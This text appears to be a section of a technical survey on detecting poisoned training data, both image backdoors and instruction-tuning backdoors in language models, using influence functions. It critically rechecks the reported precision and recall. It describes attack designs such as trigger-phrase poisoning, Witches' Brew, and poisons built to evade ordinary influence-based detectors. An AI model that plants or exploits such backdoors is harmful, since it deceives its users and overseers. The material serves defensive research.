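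Removing z from a training set of n samples changes the error on t by about S/n. A positive score means the error would rise without z, so z supports the prediction. Koh and Liang put a minus sign in front, which makes the scores of supporting samples negative. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) reverses the sign, as this section does, which makes a "drop" in influence easier to follow.

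Suppose a model's only parameter, θ, is its prediction for the next number, and its error on a number x is ½(x − θ)². Training on 1, 2, 3 and 10 sets θ to their mean, 4. The test example is 9. The gradient is 4 − 10 = −6 for the training sample 10 and 4 − 9 = −5 for the test example, and H is 1, so S is 30. Removing the 10 should raise the test error by 30/4, or 7.5. When the model is retrained without the 10, θ falls to 2 and the test error rises from 12.5 to 24.5, an increase of 12. The estimate has the right sign but is too small, because the formula assumes a tiny change in the sample's weight and the 10 is a quarter of the data.

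Removing one image from tens of thousands is a much smaller change. Koh and Liang removed influential images from MNIST one at a time and retrained a simple linear classifier, and the predicted changes closely matched the actual ones. But poisoned samples act as a group, and a defender wants to remove all of them. In *Rescaled Influence Functions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) found that ordinary influence functions tend to underestimate the effect of removals when a model has about as many parameters as samples, or more. They also constructed simple poisoning attacks that would fool a detector based on ordinary influence functions but not one based on their rescaled version.

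The Hessian is also far too large to compute directly, since it has a trillion entries for a model with a million parameters. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used an approximation called EK-FAC to calculate influence for language models with up to 52 billion parameters. EK-FAC was about as accurate as the usual estimators and much faster. However, they warn that influence functions in neural networks poorly match the results of retraining and describe only what happens close to the trained parameters. A detector based on influence functions therefore has to rely mainly on comparing samples with each other.

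### What the comparison adds

Let t′ be the transformed test example. The change in a training sample's influence is

S(z, t′) − S(z, t) = (∇L(t′) − ∇L(t))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The comparison is thus another influence score, but it uses the difference between two test gradients instead of the gradient of one test example. Repeating it for other transformations takes little compute, because the gradients of the training samples stay the same. However, the subtraction does not cancel errors in the approximate Hessian. It also does not correct for unusual clean samples with large gradients, whose influence can change a lot for that reason alone.

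As with the probing methods, either a large change or an unusually small one can indicate a poison. If the transformation breaks the link between the test example and the poisons, the poisons' influence should fall. If it changes everything except the trigger, their influence should stay the same while the influence of clean samples changes. The image detector below relies on the first effect and the text detector on the second.

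### Starting from one misclassified image

In *Delta-Influence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) describe Δ-Influence, a method for detecting poisoned training images that needs only one test image affected by the attack and no knowledge of how the attack works. They developed it because plain influence scores often fail to identify the poisoned samples that caused a wrong prediction.

Δ-Influence first scores every training sample by its influence on the wrong prediction. It then changes the label of the test image, applies a transformation such as blurring, rotation or a colour change, and scores the training samples again. It repeats this for n transformations and flags a sample if

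(number of transformations under which its influence drops by more than τ) ≥ n − n_tol

where τ is the size of drop that counts, and n_tol is the number of transformations allowed to fail. A sample must therefore lose influence under nearly all the transformations.

An invented example shows why both the label and the image should change. A photograph of a cat contains a trigger, and the model gives "aeroplane" a probability of 0.9 and "cat" 0.1. If we ignore the Hessian and consider only the network's last layer to keep the arithmetic simple, the influence of a training sample is the similarity between its features and those of the test image, multiplied by a number that compares the errors in their predicted probabilities.

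Suppose that two images have a similarity of 1 if they share a working trigger and 0.2 otherwise. Suppose also that the model gives "aeroplane" a probability of 0.9 for both the poisoned image and a clean aeroplane photograph. If a transformation destroys the trigger, the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 for the poisoned image.

| Test image and label | Influence of a poison | Influence of a clean aeroplane |
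|---|---|---|
| Original, "aeroplane" | 0.020 | 0.004 |
| Transformed, trigger survives, "cat" | −0.180 | −0.036 |
| Transformed, trigger destroyed, "cat" | −0.004 | −0.004 |

The poison's influence drops by 0.200 if the trigger survives the transformation and by 0.024 if it doesn't. For the clean aeroplane, the drops are 0.040 and 0.008. With τ at 0.02, the poison's drop exceeds τ under every transformation, but the clean aeroplane's drop exceeds it only when the trigger survives. Requiring a drop larger than τ under nearly all transformations therefore avoids flagging the clean aeroplane, provided that enough of the transformations destroy the trigger.

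In this two-class example, changing the label alone would multiply every score by −9. The drops would be large, but they would rank the samples in the same order as plain influence does, so they would add no new evidence. Changing the image alone would not reduce the poison's influence. It would stay at 0.020 if the trigger survived, and rise to 0.036 if the transformation destroyed the trigger, because the model's larger error on the label "aeroplane" would outweigh the lower similarity. Changing both the image and the label reduces the poison's influence whether or not the trigger survives. Real networks have more classes and layers, so the two parts will not separate this neatly.

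The approach also suits attacks that add no trigger to the test image. Witches' Brew, for example, adjusts the noise in its poisoned images until their gradients align with the gradient that would make the model misclassify the target photograph. An influence function measures nearly the same alignment, but also includes the Hessian. The attacker can hide the noise from people, but can't easily remove the alignment without weakening the attack.

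### Few poisons and one known failure

The tests covered three kinds of attack and three image datasets. In *Delta-Influence* (2024), an earlier version of the work, the attacks on CIFAR-10 used 500 poisoned samples, or 1% of the training set, and most of those on CIFAR-100 used 125, or 0.25%.

At the lower rate, even a detector that caught every poison could flag at most about 14 of the 49,875 clean images and still reach 90% precision.

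Li, Li and colleagues compared Δ-Influence with five other detection methods and combined it with five methods for unlearning the flagged samples, including retraining without them. They report that Δ-Influence gave the best unlearning in every setting. This result is useful for someone repairing a model, but it is weak evidence that the list of flagged samples is accurate.

The starting image may be the harder requirement, because models also make mistakes without being attacked. A CIFAR-10 model with 95% accuracy misclassifies 500 of the 10,000 standard test images, and a defender who started with one of those would be tracing an error that no attack caused. With a fixed threshold, the method can flag no images at all, whereas PatchSearch always passes on 20 patches. But some clean training images probably contribute strongly to ordinary errors, and their influence could also drop sharply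 when the test image and its label change.

A defender screening a new dataset for backdoors will often have no test example that contains the trigger, so Δ-Influence is better suited to investigating a known failure than to routine screening.

### Reversing the meaning of a text

In *Detecting Instruction Fine-tuning Attack on Language Models with Influence Function*, Jiawei Li (2025) applied a similar comparison to instruction-tuning data, the examples that teach a language model to carry out requests. The attack used the trigger phrase "James Bond". In the main set-up, 1,000 of the 50,000 training examples contained the phrase and were labelled positive, whatever the text said. A model trained on this data tends to classify hostile text that mentions James Bond as positive or harmless.

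The detector reverses the meaning of the test examples, for instance by putting "Sorry, NOT" before the text and "!!!" after it. A clean training example that supported the original prediction should then tend to work against the new one. The poisoned examples should still push the model towards a positive label, because the name is still in the text. The detector looks for training examples whose strong influence does not reverse.

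A detection rule has to require strong influence as well as stability because most training examples have almost no influence. Their scores cluster narrowly around zero and change little under any transformation, so a rule based only on stability would flag thousands of irrelevant examples.

With the "Sorry, NOT" transformation alone, the detector flagged 653 examples, 23 of them poisons, for a precision of 3.5%. If these examples came from the full dataset, where 2% were poisons, the detector found 2.3% of the poisons and was less than twice as precise as random selection.

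For this test, Jiawei Li used the 100 test examples with the highest concentration of the trigger words. A defender who doesn't know the trigger could not select examples this way. The detector itself never uses the trigger phrase, but the poisons might have had much less influence to detect on randomly chosen test examples.

A January 2026 version of the work uses six meaning-reversing transformations in three categories and combines their results in two ways. The variance rule measures how much a training example's influence varies across the transformations, and treats strong, stable influence as suspicious. In the voting rule, each transformation marks examples separately, and the rule flags any example marked by enough transformations.

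### Checking the reported results

The main comparison of these rules appears to use 1,000 examples, 33 of them poisoned (3.3%). These counts reproduce the reported precision, recall and F1. The numbers of flagged examples and the accuracies below follow from these counts.

| Rule | Examples flagged | Poisons among them | Recall | Precision | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One transformation | about 943 | 33 | 100% | 3.5% | 6.8% | 9% |
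| Variance | 50 | 33 | 100% | 66% | 79.5% | 98.3% |
| Voting | 30 | 30 | 91% | 100% | 95.2% | 99.7% |

The single transformation has full recall only because it flags nearly everything. Flagging all 1,000 examples would give a precision of 3.3%, almost the same as its 3.5%. This result can't come from the test described above, because finding 23 poisons would be full recall only if there were no others. Jiawei Li nevertheless uses the 3.5% as the baseline for the two combined rules.

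The published accuracy for voting, 95.0%, is inconsistent with the other figures. Perfect precision means the rule raised no false alarms, and 91% recall means it missed three poisoned samples. Three errors in 1,000 decisions give an accuracy of 99.7%, while 95.0% would require 50 errors. The F1 score is consistent with the precision and recall, so the accuracy figure is probably wrong.

If the precision and recall are right, both rules work well on this data, but the sample is small. Finding 30 of 33 poisons is compatible with a true recall from about 76% to 98%, and flagging none of 967 clean examples is compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 0.3%. If the false positive rate were 0.3%, the precision of voting would be about 86% at the full dataset's 2% poison rate, and about 23% at a poison rate of 0.1%.

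The variance rule wrongly flagged 17 of the 967 clean examples, or 1.8%. At a poison rate of 0.5%, its precision would be about 22% even if it caught every poisoned example. On the test data, the false alarms did little harm. After Jiawei Li removed the 50 flagged examples and retrained the model, the share of positive predictions returned to the level of a model trained on clean data.

### How a vote can improve weak tests

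Suppose that each of six transformations marks 80% of the poisons and 20% of the clean examples, and that their errors are independent. At a poison rate of 3.3%, one transformation alone has a precision of 12%. The results of a vote depend on how many marks it requires:

| Marks required | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 6 | 98% | 9.9% | 25% |
| At least 4 of 6 | 90% | 1.7% | 64% |
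| At least 5 of 6 | 66% | 0.16% | 93% |
| All 6 | 26% | 0.006% | 99% |

Requiring four marks raises both recall and precision above those of a single transformation. Each extra mark required after the fourth lowers recall a lot. The same arithmetic applies to the counting rule in Δ-Influence, where n_tol sets how many transformations can fail.

It is optimistic to assume that the transformations fail independently, because "Sorry, NOT" and a similar phrase may fail on the same clean examples. If a short, enthusiastic film review keeps its influence under one reversal because the model ignores the added words, it may keep its influence under all six, and the vote will not remove this false positive. Transformations that work in different ways should help more than more variations of one phrase.

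Voting also can't explain the whole improvement that Jiawei Li reports. The single transformation in the table flagged about 94% of the clean examples. If all six were as weak and their errors were independent, even a unanimous vote would flag about 69% of them, or some 670. For a unanimous vote to bring the expected number of false alarms below one, each transformation would have to flag fewer than about a third of the clean examples. Either the other transformations were much better than this one, or the combined rules used stricter thresholds. Comparing the vote with the best single transformation would be more informative.

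### Testing on an unfamiliar category of transformation

Jiawei Li also tested whether the method depends on particular transformations by holding out one category at a time and evaluating the detector on it. The average F1 was 86% (with a standard deviation of about five percentage points), below the 95.2% for voting but above the 79.5% for the variance rule.

If the detector had been fitted to particular added phrases, F1 should have fallen much further, as AUC did when anomaly detectors trained on one alteration were tested on another. The text detector is less likely to fail that way because it uses the transformed text only to compute new influence scores and doesn't learn to recognise it.

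Jiawei Li concludes that the method learns general backdoor patterns, but the test supports a narrower claim. Holding out a category changes the transformation while the attack stays the same. The poisons still depend on one phrase and one false label, and every category still reverses the meaning of the text. A stronger test would keep the detector's settings fixed and change the trigger, the attacker's aim or both.

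The wording still matters in some tasks. Using only a prefix such as "Sorry NOT" or "!!! NO" made little difference to the sentiment results. On GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, adding "What is the opposite of" before the question and "???" after it reversed the influence of many training examples, though less cleanly than in the sentiment task. "Do NOT calculate" shifted influence only slightly. A mathematics problem has no obvious opposite, so it is less clear how a clean example's influence should change.

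Grosse and colleagues found that the influence of a training text in their language models fell almost to zero when its key phrases appeared in the opposite order. A large change in influence may therefore reflect a change in wording rather than meaning. For a detector that treats stable influence as suspicious, this sensitivity to wording could make clean examples easier to rule out, but poisons might also lose influence if a transformation moved the words surrounding the trigger.

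### Other tasks and models

The sentiment tests used T5-small, a very small language model by current standards. For GSM8K, Jiawei Li used DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, with 1.3 billion parameters, and ranked the examples whose strong influence survived a single transformation:

| Highest-ranked examples | Poisons among them | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 60% |
| 20 | 8 | 40% |
| 50 | 11 | 22% |
| 100 | 15 | 15% |

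The ranking is most useful near the top, since only four of the examples ranked 51st to 100th were poisons. Removing the top 100 examples and retraining stopped the model from producing the attacker's chosen output, with no loss of accuracy. The ranking could also help an investigator, who would find six poisons by reading only the top ten examples.

Memory limits ruled out the combined rules on TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters. At a 5% poison rate, a simple threshold on influence found all the poisoned samples, but its precision was only 5.9%, so it flagged about 85% of the data. The influence calculation can therefore run on another type of model, but the result has little value for detection, and the six-transformation method remains untested on TinyLlama.

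The sentiment experiments also tested a simpler defence, which removes the examples on which the model has the highest error. The 1,000 highest-error examples contained no poisons, whereas 1,000 picked at random from the full dataset would have contained about 20. The model had apparently learned the trigger so well that the poisons were among the easiest examples. This favours influence over error as a signal, though not necessarily over every alternative.

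### Whether influence is the right signal for language models

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, compared three influence methods with representation similarity, which simply compares the model's internal features for a test example with those for each training example. They used two language models with about seven billion parameters each and poisoned the instructions with one, three or five different triggers. For each test example, they took as many top-ranked training examples as there were poisons with the same trigger, so precision and recall are equal:

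| Number of triggers | Influence methods | Representation similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73–79% | 98–100% |
| 3 | 21–35% | 95–99% |
| 5 | 18–27% | 89–91% |

The decline may look worse than it would be for a defender, because an example with a different trigger counts as an error here even though a defender would want to remove it too. But even with one trigger, the simpler method was clearly better. Jiawei Li tested only one trigger phrase, and the results for several triggers suggest that this leaves an obvious gap in the evidence for the text detector.

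In another test, 20 of 250 training examples were harmful. Representation similarity ranked a harmful example first at least 96% of the time. The influence methods did so 0.1% to 21% of the time, compared with 8% for random guessing.

Li, Zhao and colleagues suggest several causes. To make the Hessian invertible, researchers usually add a small constant to its diagonal. In a large model, applying the resulting inverse can be nearly the same as multiplying every gradient by one number, so the calculation reduces to comparing gradients directly. The distance that the parameters move can also be a poor measure of how much behaviour changes. Training on harmless examples and training on harmful ones moved the parameters equally far, but attack success rose by 0.24 percentage points after the harmless training and by about 91 after the harmful training.

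These experiments don't directly contradict either detector, because they did not use EK-FAC or compare scores before and after a transformation. They do show that a new influence method should be compared with representation similarity, which requires no gradients or Hessian and could use the same transformed test examples. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) also cites several studies in which influence estimates for language models only weakly matched the actual effect of removing or reweighting data.

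*f-INE* (2025) describes a way to estimate influence that allows for random differences between training runs, which can help find poisons. On instructions poisoned to make a model write negatively about Joe Biden, the 20% of examples with the highest influence included more than 60% of the poisons, compared with 44% for an older method called LESS. Both methods did better than random selection, which would have found 20%, but a defender who relied on either one alone would have to discard a fifth of the data and would still miss more than a third of the poisons.

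Text filtering can fail even when the defender has plenty of known poisoned samples. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on such samples, and it reached only about 30% accuracy over five classes, where chance is 20%.
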